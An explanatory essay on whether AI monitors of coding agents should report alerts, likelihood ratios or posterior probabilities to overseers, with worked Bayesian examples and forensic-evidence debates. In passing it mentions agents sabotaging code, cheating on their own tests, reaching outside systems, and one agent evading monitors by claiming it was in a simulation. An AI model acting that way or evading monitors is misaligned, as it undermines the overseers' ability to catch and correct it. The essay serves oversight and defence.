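# What an AI monitor should report to its overseers: alerts, evidence strength or final probabilities

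## Three things a monitor can report

An AI monitor reads the actions or outputs of another AI system and reports possible misconduct. The overseer receives the report and decides what to do about it. The overseer is usually a person, but a company can also use another model. Much of the current interest in monitors comes from companies that let AI agents work on the companies' own research. These agents are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and calling software tools. An agent with access to training code or safety tests could sabotage them.

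A coding agent works on a programming task for minutes or hours and leaves a transcript, a record of what it wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how the leading AI companies review these transcripts. After the agent has acted, a separate model reads the transcript and flags it if something looks suspicious. A human reviewer then examines the flagged activity, judges whether it is concerning and decides on a response.

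The process can be quick. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's disclosures that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these, after automated filters and AI summaries have narrowed them down. The information a monitor attaches to a transcript therefore affects both whether anyone opens it and what the reader then believes about it.

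### Alert, likelihood ratio, posterior

Many monitors start from a score, a number that rises with suspicion. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested several detectors of agents that an outsider had redirected by planting instructions in the material the agent reads. One of them, AlignmentCheck, gives a language model the user's task and a list of the agent's actions so far, and has it judge whether the newest step serves a purpose that did not come from the user. In one version of the test, each step's score was the probability that the model gave to the answer "true", and the transcript's score was the highest step score.

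A designer can turn such a score into three different reports.

The simplest is a **raw alert**, a yes-or-no flag that the monitor sends when the score passes a threshold. For their main tests, Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. Some monitors skip the score and answer yes or no directly. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors this way. Two rates describe how well an alert works. Sensitivity is the share of misconduct cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. (*AutoMonitor-Bench* reports the miss rate, which is 1 minus the sensitivity, and calls the false positive rate the false alarm rate.) A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more innocent work.

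A **likelihood ratio**, or evidence strength, is how many times more probable the observation is if there was misconduct than if there was none. When the observation is only that the monitor sent an alert, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A ratio of 1 means the observation is worthless as evidence, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of innocence. The calculation does not depend on how common misconduct is.

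A **posterior probability**, or final probability, is the probability that misconduct occurred, given both the evidence and the base rate. The base rate, or prior, is the share of cases that are misconduct, before taking the monitor's observation into account. An overseer can check against the record whether posteriors are calibrated. If a monitor is calibrated, about 29% of the transcripts to which it gives a 29% probability of misconduct turn out to be misconduct.

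### How the three fit together

Bayes' theorem connects them, and its odds form is the easiest to use. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4.

Write M for misconduct, I for innocence and E for what the monitor observed. P(E | M) is the probability of the observation given misconduct. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each explanation after the observation:

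P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E)

P(I | E) = P(E | I) × P(I) / P(E)

Divide the top line by the bottom one. P(E), the overall probability of seeing that observation, appears in both and cancels:

P(M | E) / P(I | E) = [P(M) / P(I)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | I)]

In words:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

To get back from odds to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

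Papers that evaluate monitors tend to use the same theorem in a different dress. They ask for the precision of an alert, the share of flagged cases that are misconduct, which medicine calls the positive predictive value. With π for the base rate, Abbasi and colleagues compute it as

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct, gives the same formula and defines the result as the probability that a flagged case is malicious. Precision is therefore the posterior probability that a transcript is malicious when the overseer knows only that the monitor flagged it.

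By this formula, the same likelihood ratio gives very different probabilities at different base rates. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were attacks. The prior odds were 2 to 98 and the posterior odds 1 to 12.2, so the likelihood ratio was about 4. On a test set where half the sessions are attacks, an alert with that ratio would be right 80% of the time. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and AutoMonitor-Bench pairs every case of misbehaviour with a benign one. Precision measured on such test sets doesn't predict precision in a workplace where misconduct is rare.

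The likelihood ratio carries over better to new settings because it doesn't depend on the base rate, but it still depends on what the harmless sessions are like. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the mix of harmless sessions, by adding or removing ones that are hard to tell from attacks, the detector's precision at a 2% attack rate varied between 3.9% and 11.7%. This corresponds to likelihood ratios from about 2 to about 6.5.

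### A million transcripts

Suppose a company collects 1,000,000 transcripts from its coding agents, and 100 of them contain misconduct, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The monitor flags 90% of the transcripts with misconduct and 1% of the innocent ones.

The monitor flags 90 of the 100 misconduct transcripts and 1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is 9,999. The overseer gets 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are true, so the precision is 0.9%. The odds form gives the same answer. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 1 to 111, a probability of 0.9%.

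These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and real ones will differ. A monitor that flags 1% of everything is noisier than Anthropic's, which flags one or two transcripts per thousand. The base rate depends heavily on what counts as misconduct. In 2026, after its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access (which is not misconduct in itself), and a model then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The rate would be much higher if misconduct included agents cheating on their own tests, so one in 10,000 is a middling assumption.

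For any one of those 10,089 alerts, the chance that the agent is guilty is less than one in a hundred. An overseer who reads in the vendor's documentation that the monitor is "90% sensitive, 1% false positives" might still conclude that the agent is probably guilty, because the monitor is rarely wrong about innocent agents. This mistake is **base-rate neglect**, giving the base rate too little weight when judging what a piece of evidence shows. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1970s. The overseer has read the 90%, which is the probability of an alert given misconduct, as the probability of misconduct given an alert. The 1% sounds negligible, but it applies to nearly a million innocent transcripts.

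We can measure the size of the mistake with the overseer's effective likelihood ratio, which is their odds after seeing the evidence divided by their odds before. It shows how much weight they gave the evidence. If the overseer accepted a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and is 90% sure of guilt after the alert, their odds went from 1:9,999 to 9:1. That is an effective likelihood ratio of about 90,000, but the alert warranted only 90.

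Counts make the error less likely, or at least easier to spot. "Of 10,089 flagged transcripts, 90 are misconduct" uses natural frequencies, which express probabilities as numbers of cases. It gives the same proportion as "0.9%" but makes the number of false alerts easier to see.

### Two kinds of alert

So far every alert has counted the same, but some transcripts score far above the threshold and others barely pass it. A designer can divide the scores into ranges called score bands, each with its own likelihood ratio. The monitor treats all scores within a band as the same kind of result. Suppose that the alerts fall into a strong band and a weak band as follows.

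| Result | Share of misconduct | Share of innocent transcripts | Likelihood ratio | Misconduct transcripts | Innocent transcripts | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong band | 40% | 0.01% | 4,000 | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| Weak band | 50% | 0.99% | about 50 | 50 | 9,899 | 0.5% |
| All alerts | 90% | 1% | 90 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| No alert | 10% | 99% | about 0.1 | 10 | 989,901 | 0.001% |

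With raw alerts, the overseer gets the same flag for transcripts in the strong and weak bands, even though a strong-band transcript has a 29% chance of being misconduct and a weak-band one has a 0.5% chance. The likelihood ratio of 90 for alerts in general is an average of the two bands and is inaccurate for both. It is close to the weak band's ratio because 99% of the false alerts are weak.

The loss wastes reviewers' time. Reviewers who read 50 transcripts picked at random from the raw alerts should expect to find less than one case of misconduct, compared with about 14 if they pick from the strong band. The strong band has only 140 transcripts and contains 40 of the 100 cases. The weak band contains another 50, but reviewers would have to read about 200 transcripts to find each one.

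The bottom row shows that the absence of an alert is also evidence. A transcript without an alert is about a tenth as likely to contain misconduct as it was before the monitor read it. But ten cases of misconduct remain among the 989,911 transcripts that nobody has any reason to open. Anthropic found that new monitors it was testing would have missed one of its four incidents because they accepted the agent's written claim that it was working in a simulation.

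Even in the strong band, most of the agents are innocent, because a likelihood ratio of 4,000 raises odds of 1 to 9,999 to only about 4 to 10. The probability of misconduct also depends heavily on how common misconduct is. If it were ten times as common, at 1 in 1,000, the same strong-band result would mean an 80% chance of misconduct. At 1 in 100,000, it would mean about 4%. The monitor's observation and its likelihood ratio would be the same in all of these cases.

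The designer therefore has to choose which of three reports to show beside a strong-band transcript, or whether to show more than one. If the report is "flagged", the overseer has to work out both how strong the evidence is and how common misconduct is. If it is "4,000 times more probable if there was misconduct", the overseer still needs a base rate and has to do the multiplication, at least roughly, in their head. If it is "29% probability of misconduct", the overseer has no arithmetic to do, but somebody has already chosen a base rate of 1 in 10,000. An overseer who knows something about this particular agent would have to take that base rate out before putting a better one in.

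## Deciding who supplies the base rate

A monitor that reports a likelihood ratio leaves the overseer to supply the base rate, while a posterior already includes one. Both approaches have serious defenders, mostly in fields where people debated this question long before anyone monitored AI agents.

### The case for reporting evidence strength

Salamon and Rayhawk make the case with a coin example in their blog post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that the coin is unfair, and they know that an unfair coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times. Jane gets five heads and concludes that there is a 65% chance the coin is unfair. James gets four heads and a tail and concludes that the chance is 39%.

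If they now compare notes, the obvious compromise is the average, 52%. The correct answer is 83%. A head is 1.5 times as probable from the unfair coin as from a fair one (0.75 / 0.5), and a tail is half as probable (0.25 / 0.5). This gives

Jane's likelihood ratio = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

James's likelihood ratio = 1.5⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 2.5

Together their flips are about 19 times as probable if the coin is unfair. The prior odds were 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are about 4.8 to 1, or 83%.

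No weighted average of Jane's 65% and James's 39% can reach 83%. James's flips raised his probability that the coin is unfair from 20% to 39%, so they should make Jane more confident that it is, even though 39% is lower than her 65%. Multiplying their posterior odds also gives the wrong answer, 55%, because it counts the 20% prior twice.

An overseer can misread a monitor's posterior in the same way. A 0.5% probability of misconduct could come from a weak-band alert at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, which is evidence of guilt with a likelihood ratio of 50. It could also come from a transcript without an alert, at a base rate of 5%, which is evidence of innocence. Someone who wants to add this report to other evidence needs to know which it was. (Multiplying ratios, as Jane and James do, also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent once we know whether the coin is fair, and two monitors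 that read the same transcript often aren't.)

Forensic scientists make a similar argument about expert evidence in court. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* (2021), an article on evidence from pathologists and anthropologists, argues that experts are not competent to assess the prior odds, because these depend on all the information in the case except the expert's own findings. The same applies to the posterior odds, which are calculated from the prior odds. The expert is left to report the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the findings are under each account of what happened, and the court supplies the prior odds. A monitor that has read one transcript is in a similar position if it knows nothing about the agent's record or what other security systems have found.

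The analogy is imperfect because a jury hears all the evidence in one case, whereas a reviewer working through a queue of alerts may have a few minutes for each and no other information. Courts also keep the prior away from the expert for reasons of principle, such as the presumption of innocence, that hardly apply to deciding which transcripts to open. The people who run the monitor may know the base rate better than the reviewer does, since they can see the results of everyone's reviews.

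### The case for reporting the posterior

A likelihood ratio by itself isn't enough to make a decision. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) gives the example of a shooting in which each of 100,000 guns is equally likely to be the weapon. A comparison links the bullet to one of them with a likelihood ratio of 10,000, but the posterior odds that this gun was the weapon are still only about 1 to 10.

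What an overseer should do depends on the posterior and on what is at stake. Suppose that reading a transcript costs C and that catching a case of misconduct is worth B. The company pays C whether or not there is misconduct, and gains B only if there is. If the probability of misconduct is p, the expected gain from a review is

p × B − C

and the review is worthwhile when

**p > C / B**

If a review costs $50 of somebody's time and a catch is worth $20,000, the threshold for review is a probability of 0.25%, or odds of 1 to 399. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the evidence has to multiply them by 9,999 / 399, or about 25, to reach the threshold.

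By this rule, even a weak-band alert, with its 0.5% probability, is worth opening, because a $50 review has an expected return of about $100. This assumes that reviewers recognise misconduct whenever it is there. If they miss half of it, the expected return falls to about $50 and the weak band only breaks even.

The threshold stays at 0.25% whatever the base rate is. The likelihood ratio that a transcript needs in order to reach it does not:

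| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability after a weak-band alert | Probability after a strong-band alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.25 | 34% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 5% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 0.5% | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 250 | 0.05% | 4% |

A company that tells its reviewers to open everything with a ratio above 25 has therefore assumed a base rate, even if nobody wrote it down.

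Reviewers often have time for only the most suspicious transcripts, say the top 50. If the same base rate applies to every transcript, they can pick those 50 without knowing it, because sorting by likelihood ratio gives the same order as sorting by posterior. They need the base rate to decide where to stop, or to compare transcripts from agents with different records.

### Readers with different stakes

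One overseer may use a report to decide whether to read the transcript, while another uses the same report to decide whether to halt the agent. Bickel (2016), in *Reporting Bayes factors or probabilities to decision makers of unknown loss functions*, works out what a scientist should report when the scientist doesn't know what the readers stand to lose.

In this analysis, a reader's cost ratio is the loss from acting on a false hypothesis divided by the loss from failing to act on a true one. The reader acts when the odds exceed this ratio. In the transcript example, a needless review loses $50 and a missed case loses $19,950 (the $20,000 less the cost of the review), so the threshold is again 1 to 399. Halting an agent takes more evidence. If a needless halt wastes $5,000 of work and failing to halt a guilty agent loses $20,000, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. At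 the example's base rate, a strong-band alert exceeds that threshold and a weak-band alert doesn't.

Now suppose the scientist reports the wrong odds. This only matters to readers whose cost ratio lies between the reported odds and the better ones, because nobody else would act differently. Bickel assumes that cost ratios are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that one between 0.01 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. The expected regret is then proportional to

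|log(reported odds) − log(better odds)|

so a tenfold error is equally bad anywhere on the scale.

If the scientist knows only that the odds lie somewhere in a range, the report with the smallest worst-case regret is the geometric mean of the two ends. Say the base rate could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The posterior odds after a strong-band alert then lie between about 0.04 and 4. Their geometric mean is 0.4, a probability of 29%, whereas averaging the two probabilities (4% and 80%) would give 42%. Bickel also allows for cases where overstating the odds is worse than understating them, by a factor κ called the caution ratio. The report becomes

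(lower odds^κ × upper odds)^(1/(κ + 1))

and with κ = 3 the 29% drops to 11%.

This analysis doesn't favour the posterior over the likelihood ratio, since the same formula works for a range of ratios. But it does show that a tenfold error in the base rate distorts the posterior exactly as much as a tenfold error in the likelihood ratio. It also covers a single reader with a known cost ratio, who only needs to know which side of the threshold the odds fall on. A raw alert would be enough for that reader, provided the designer set it at the right posterior. A company with only three or four decisions to make could work out the cost ratio for each one and wouldn't need Bickel's assumption about how those ratios are spread.

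### Converting one report into the other

A posterior and a likelihood ratio are less different than the argument so far suggests. Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives

**likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds**

A strong-band posterior of 29% is odds of about 0.4, and dividing by the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 recovers the ratio of 4,000. Salamon and Rayhawk use the same step. In their example, a perfect reasoner who heard "65%" and "39%", and knew that both people had started at 20%, could work out what evidence they had seen and arrive at 83%.

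An overseer who wants to use a different base rate can also change it directly, without calculating the likelihood ratio first:

new posterior odds = reported posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The two reports contain the same information if the base rate is printed next to the posterior. Without it, a posterior of "29%" could mean a likelihood ratio of 4,000 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 400 at 1 in 1,000, or 40 at 1 in 100. Rounding can also destroy the information, because nobody can recover a likelihood ratio from "0%" or "over 99%". And if the designer asks a language model how likely misconduct is, the answer may not rest on a definite base rate to divide out.

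The conversion matters most when the overseer knows something the monitor doesn't. If a weak-band alert comes from a group of agents of which 1 in 100 misbehave, the prior odds are 1 to 99 rather than 1 to 9,999, so the overseer multiplies the reported odds by 101. This raises the probability of misconduct from 0.5% to 34%, which is above the 20% threshold for halting the agent. The expected return on a $50 review rises from about $100 to nearly $7,000.

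The overseer has to be careful not to count the same fact twice. If the monitor's base rate already accounted for the agent's group, 34% is far too high. An overseer also double counts by reading an alarming transcript, concluding from it that the agent is prone to misbehave, and then applying the monitor's likelihood ratio for that transcript.

### Priors inside the likelihood ratio

Reporting a likelihood ratio only partly leaves priors to somebody else, although its defenders like it because it seems to do so entirely. "Misconduct" covers many behaviours, and a monitor detects some better than others. The probability of an alert given misconduct is therefore an average over those behaviours, weighted by how likely each is when misconduct occurs.

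Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, write this out for a trial. Suppose there are several scenarios in which the defendant is guilty and several in which the defendant is innocent. Let L be the probability of the evidence in a given scenario, and w the weight of that scenario among those on its side. Then

likelihood ratio = (sum of L × w over the guilty scenarios) / (sum of L × w over the innocent scenarios)

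The weights are prior probabilities that somebody has to choose, though they are separate from the prior probability of guilt, which stays outside the ratio.

In the running example, 40 of the 100 misconduct transcripts fell in the strong band. Suppose that in 80 of the 100 the agent cheated on its own tests, and that 38 of those 80 reached the strong band. In the other 20 the agent sabotaged code in ways that look like ordinary bugs, and only 2 of those reached the strong band. Since 0.01% of innocent transcripts also fall in the strong band, its likelihood ratio is 4,750 for cheating, 1,000 for sabotage and 4,000 for misconduct as a whole. If the mix were instead 20 cases of cheating and 80 of sabotage, with the same monitor and the same overall base rate, the ratio for misconduct would drop to 1,750 and the posterior would drop from 29% to 15%.

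The weights can matter far more than this. *Understanding Bayes*, a statistics tutorial, considers a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100. If the only alternative to a fair coin is one with a 60% chance of heads, the result favours the alternative by 7.5 to 1. If the alternative is instead any of 21 equally weighted coins, with chances of heads evenly spaced from 0 to 100%, the ratio is 0.87. The same data go from moderate evidence against the fair coin to almost no evidence, because most of the 21 coins would hardly ever produce 60 heads. If a broad definition of misconduct includes a lot of behaviour that a monitor can't detect, it can lower the monitor's likelihood ratio in the same way.

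Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, show that people can even disagree about which way the evidence points. They count one piece of evidence as stronger than another only if everyone with permissible prior beliefs would find it so. When each hypothesis is a single exact possibility, such as "the chance of heads is 75%", everyone ranks evidence by the likelihood ratio and gets the same order. People can disagree when a hypothesis covers many possibilities, as "the coin favours heads" does. Most people would take eight heads in ten flips as support for it. But the two tails would surprise someone who was already nearly certain that the coin lands heads almost every time. In the paper's example, the ten flips roughly double the tiny probability that one such person gives to the coin not favouring heads.

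Lund and Iyer point out that the weights make no difference when the evidence is equally probable in every scenario on one side. If the monitor caught cheating and sabotage at the same rate, for example, the mix wouldn't matter. Designers can get closer to this by reporting a separate ratio for each kind of misconduct, although the overseer then needs a base rate for each one. Otherwise, they can publish the mix they assumed so that overseers can adjust it. Innocent transcripts need the same treatment, because a monitor tested on easy ones will look better than it is.

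### Using someone else's ratio

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have a more basic objection. In Bayes' theorem, the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the posterior odds all belong to one person. The forensic division of labour appears to replace that person's likelihood ratio with the expert's. They argue that Bayesian decision theory doesn't justify this replacement, because the expert's ratio depends on the expert's own choices of scenarios, weights and statistical models, and another competent expert could choose differently given the same data. They would still let experts report ratios, but alongside the range of values that other reasonable models would give.

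The reply came from a group of forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call the objection a straw man. They agree that the swap is indefensible and say that nobody recommends it. In their account the expert explains the ratio, along with the methods and validation studies behind it, and then faces cross-examination. The court may accept the ratio, reject it or modify it. As for whose scenarios go into it, the expert should ideally settle them with the prosecution and the defence beforehand. They also separate the value of the evidence, which they hold is logically a likelihood ratio, from the best way to communicate it, which they leave open. (Whether jurors understand likelihood ratios is a different question again.)

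Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, answered by quoting the forensic literature. In a 1992 article on paternity cases, Bernard Robertson and a co-author had advised experts to tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson also co-wrote the reply that says nobody recommends the swap. Lund and Iyer have the stronger case here, but both sides agree on the principle that recipients have to form their own view of what the expert's number is worth.

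Lund and Iyer show how a recipient could do that. An examiner declares that glass from a suspect's clothing matches a broken window. The recipient has seen no tests of the examiner's accuracy, and assumes only that the examiner declares a match more often when the glass came from the window than when it didn't. If the recipient treats all pairs of rates that fit this assumption as equally likely, the average chance of hearing "match" is 2/3 if the glass came from the window and 1/3 if it didn't, so the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the recipient then learns that the examiner declared a match in 95% of true cases and 5% of false ones in tests, the recipient's ratio approaches 19 as the number of tests grows.

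An overseer can treat a monitor's report in the same way. Suppose the monitor reports a ratio of 4,000, but the developer tested it on only 1,000 innocent transcripts, none of which reached the strong band. An overseer who started with no idea of the false positive rate would now put it at about 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in 10,000 implied by the reported ratio. Even if the overseer accepts the 40% sensitivity, their own ratio is about 400, and the posterior at the example's base rate falls from 29% to 4%.

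The form of the report therefore matters less to an ideal recipient than the test results that come with it. Lund and Iyer say that such a recipient can work with a number, a verbal scale or a flat verdict, and that the expert should use whichever has performed best in tests. The forensic debate has since turned to how much of the test data to pass on. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* (2024) discusses an argument by Swofford and colleagues that courts should see the full table of results rather than error rates, partly because an error rate depends on how the analyst counts "inconclusive" answers. If a monitor can answer "unsure", its error rate also depends on how the analyst counts those answers.

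An overseer at a company that monitors its own agents can more easily defend using the monitor's likelihood ratio than a court can defend using an expert's. The monitor's ratio can come from counts on test transcripts that the overseer can inspect, so it depends less on personal judgment than a pathologist's opinion does. The remaining judgment is mostly in the choice of test cases, and an overseer who thinks those cases resemble the company's real transcripts has little reason to arrive at a different ratio.

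### Who should supply it

For routine review, the team that runs the monitor should supply the base rate. It can pool the results of every review, while a reviewer who opens 50 transcripts may never see a real case. The team can also set different base rates for different agents and kinds of work. The reviewer then gets a posterior probability, with the base rate printed beside it.

The overseer should supply the base rate when they have relevant information that the monitor lacks. They might be the engineer who launched the agent, or an investigator who has seen other logs. They need the likelihood ratio, or a display that lets them change the base rate and see the new posterior.

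A vendor that sells one monitor to many companies is in much the same position as the forensic expert. It doesn't know how often each customer's agents misbehave, so it should provide likelihood ratios and test results and leave the base rate to the customer. Outside auditors and regulators should also choose their own base rate, because a developer has an interest in a low one, which makes alerts look like probable false alarms.

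When nobody can estimate the base rate to within a factor of ten, the monitor can report the break-even base rate, above which a review is worth its cost. If a review costs $50 and catching misconduct is worth $20,000, a strong-band alert is worth opening when more than about 1 in 1.6 million transcripts contain misconduct, and a weak-band alert when more than about 1 in 20,000 do. An overseer who thinks the true rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 can therefore open the strong-band alert without a more precise estimate. The break-even rate for the weak-band alert falls within that range, so the company needs a better estimate to decide whether to open it.

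## Turning a monitor's score into evidence strength or a probability

For the ratio of 4,000 for a strong-band alert, we assumed that someone had measured how often the monitor gives such a score to transcripts with misconduct and to innocent ones. Few monitors come with those figures. A designer who prompts a language model to rate a transcript gets a suspicion score such as 8 out of 10, and has to find out by experiment how strong the evidence of misconduct is when the score is 8.

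### What "8 out of 10" means

A monitor's score of 8 is neither a probability nor a likelihood ratio if nobody has measured how often transcripts with that score turn out to be misconduct, or how often misconduct and innocent transcripts each get it. The score may also measure something other than whether misconduct occurred, such as its severity. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated 2,904 transcripts from 1 to 10 for the severity of a failure. On that scale, a trivial failure can correctly get a 2 even when the transcript leaves no doubt that it happened.

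Models also use the same scale differently. In one transcript, the agent saved a website token to a configuration file after correctly noting that such tokens are public by design. In another, the agent was told to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. Apollo's reference scores were 2 for the first transcript and 8 for the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both a 2, and GPT-5.5 gave both a 7.

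Across the whole set, the models ranked transcripts much better than these two cases suggest. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Those scores came from other language models that knew which failure Apollo had inserted, so the figure partly measures agreement between models. A score that ranks transcripts well but has no fixed meaning is a good candidate for calibration.

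The meaning of a score can also change with the transcript's length. In *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), Claude models rated simulated bank-transfer agents from 1 to 5. As transcripts grew past 50,000 tokens (word fragments), the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for malicious and benign transcripts shrank almost to zero. The gap recovered to more than 1.5 points in most tests when one model extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger and another scored only the ledger. Without such a fix, a designer needs separate conversions for short and long transcripts.

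### Asking for a percentage instead

A designer could ask the monitor directly for a probability, but the answer would still be generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns to sound sure or unsure from human writing, without learning how often such statements are correct.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three small open models answer mathematics questions and state their confidence. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. Training one of the models with a reward for calibration brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy, but did not make it better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

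Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and graded them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

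A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that changes such as asking for a number from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 shifted the stated confidence, although larger models were steadier. Designers usually can't look up how well a model is calibrated, either. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases and found no calibration results.

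All of these tests concern a model's confidence in its own answers to questions. A monitor's estimate that something is "80% likely to be misconduct" also depends on the base rate of misconduct, which the monitor usually hasn't been given. It is safest to treat the 80% as a raw score and calibrate it the same way as an 8 out of 10.

### How much evidence current monitors supply

AutoMonitor-Bench gives a rough idea of how well language models separate misconduct from innocence. Yang and colleagues built 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same kind of task. The pairs cover three kinds of misconduct:

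- **Safety and permission violations**, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request.
- **Sycophancy and bias**, where a misleading hint pulls a model towards a wrong answer. The benchmark includes only cases where the same model answered correctly without the hint.
- **Specification gaming**, where a model exploits a loophole to look successful. Two reviewers had to agree on each case.

Miss rates ran from below 10% to about 70% across the 22 monitors, and the monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues give detailed figures for four of them, from which we can calculate what an alert is worth:

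| Monitor | Prompt | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no | 36% | 32% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Quote evidence | 25% | 50% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes or no | 17% | 41% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Quote evidence | 13% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes or no | 15% | 36% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Quote evidence | 7% | 58% | 1.6 |
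| Qwen3-14B | Yes or no | 30% | 39% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Quote evidence | 20% | 36% | 2.2 |

Asking the monitor to quote evidence reduced misses in all four cases, but in three of them it also made an alert weaker evidence. The ratios also depend on the kind of misconduct. With the yes-or-no prompt, an alert from Gemini 2.5 Flash had a ratio of 4.2 for sycophancy but only 1.4 for specification gaming.

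A ratio of 2 would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is almost useless. Real monitors should do better. These four models are cheap and no longer recent, and many of the benign responses answer the same loaded prompts as the bad ones, so they are harder to recognize as benign than routine work. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, far below 40%. The benchmark is useful for comparing monitors, but a designer shouldn't copy its ratios into a report.

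### From score to posterior

Designers can calibrate the score in four steps to get ratios that apply to their own company. The arithmetic is easiest in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplication becomes addition.

1. Collect transcripts that people have labelled as misconduct or innocent, and run the monitor on all of them.
2. Fit a calibration curve, which gives the probability of misconduct at each score within this set.
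3. Convert that probability to log odds and subtract the log odds of misconduct in the calibration set. The result is the log likelihood ratio.
4. Add the log odds of misconduct in deployment. The result is the log posterior odds.

The third step is needed because the curve outputs a posterior, which is correct for a company where misconduct is as common as in the calibration set. The subtraction removes that base rate.

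Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 misconduct and 1,000 innocent transcripts, and the best-fitting curve is

log odds = −7 + 1.25 × score

A score of 8 gives log odds of 3, or odds of 20 to 1, so 95% of calibration transcripts that score 8 should be misconduct. Half the calibration set is misconduct, so its prior log odds are log(1) = 0. Subtracting 0 from 3 leaves a log likelihood ratio of 3, or a likelihood ratio of 20. At a deployment base rate of 1 in 10,000, the prior log odds are log(1/9,999) = −9.21. Adding the log likelihood ratio gives posterior log odds of 3 − 9.21 = −6.21, or a probability of 0.2%.

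| Score | Probability in the calibration set | Likelihood ratio | Probability in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 0.14 | 0.001% |
| 6 | 62% | 1.6 | 0.02% |
| 8 | 95% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 245 | 2.4% |

A designer who skipped the last two steps would report a 95% probability to the overseer when the correct one is 0.2%. The third step is easy to forget because it changes nothing when half the transcripts in the set show misconduct. If the set had 200 misconduct and 800 innocent transcripts, the same monitor's curve would give 83% at a score of 8, or odds of 5 to 1. Without the subtraction, the designer would report a ratio of 5 when the true ratio is 20.

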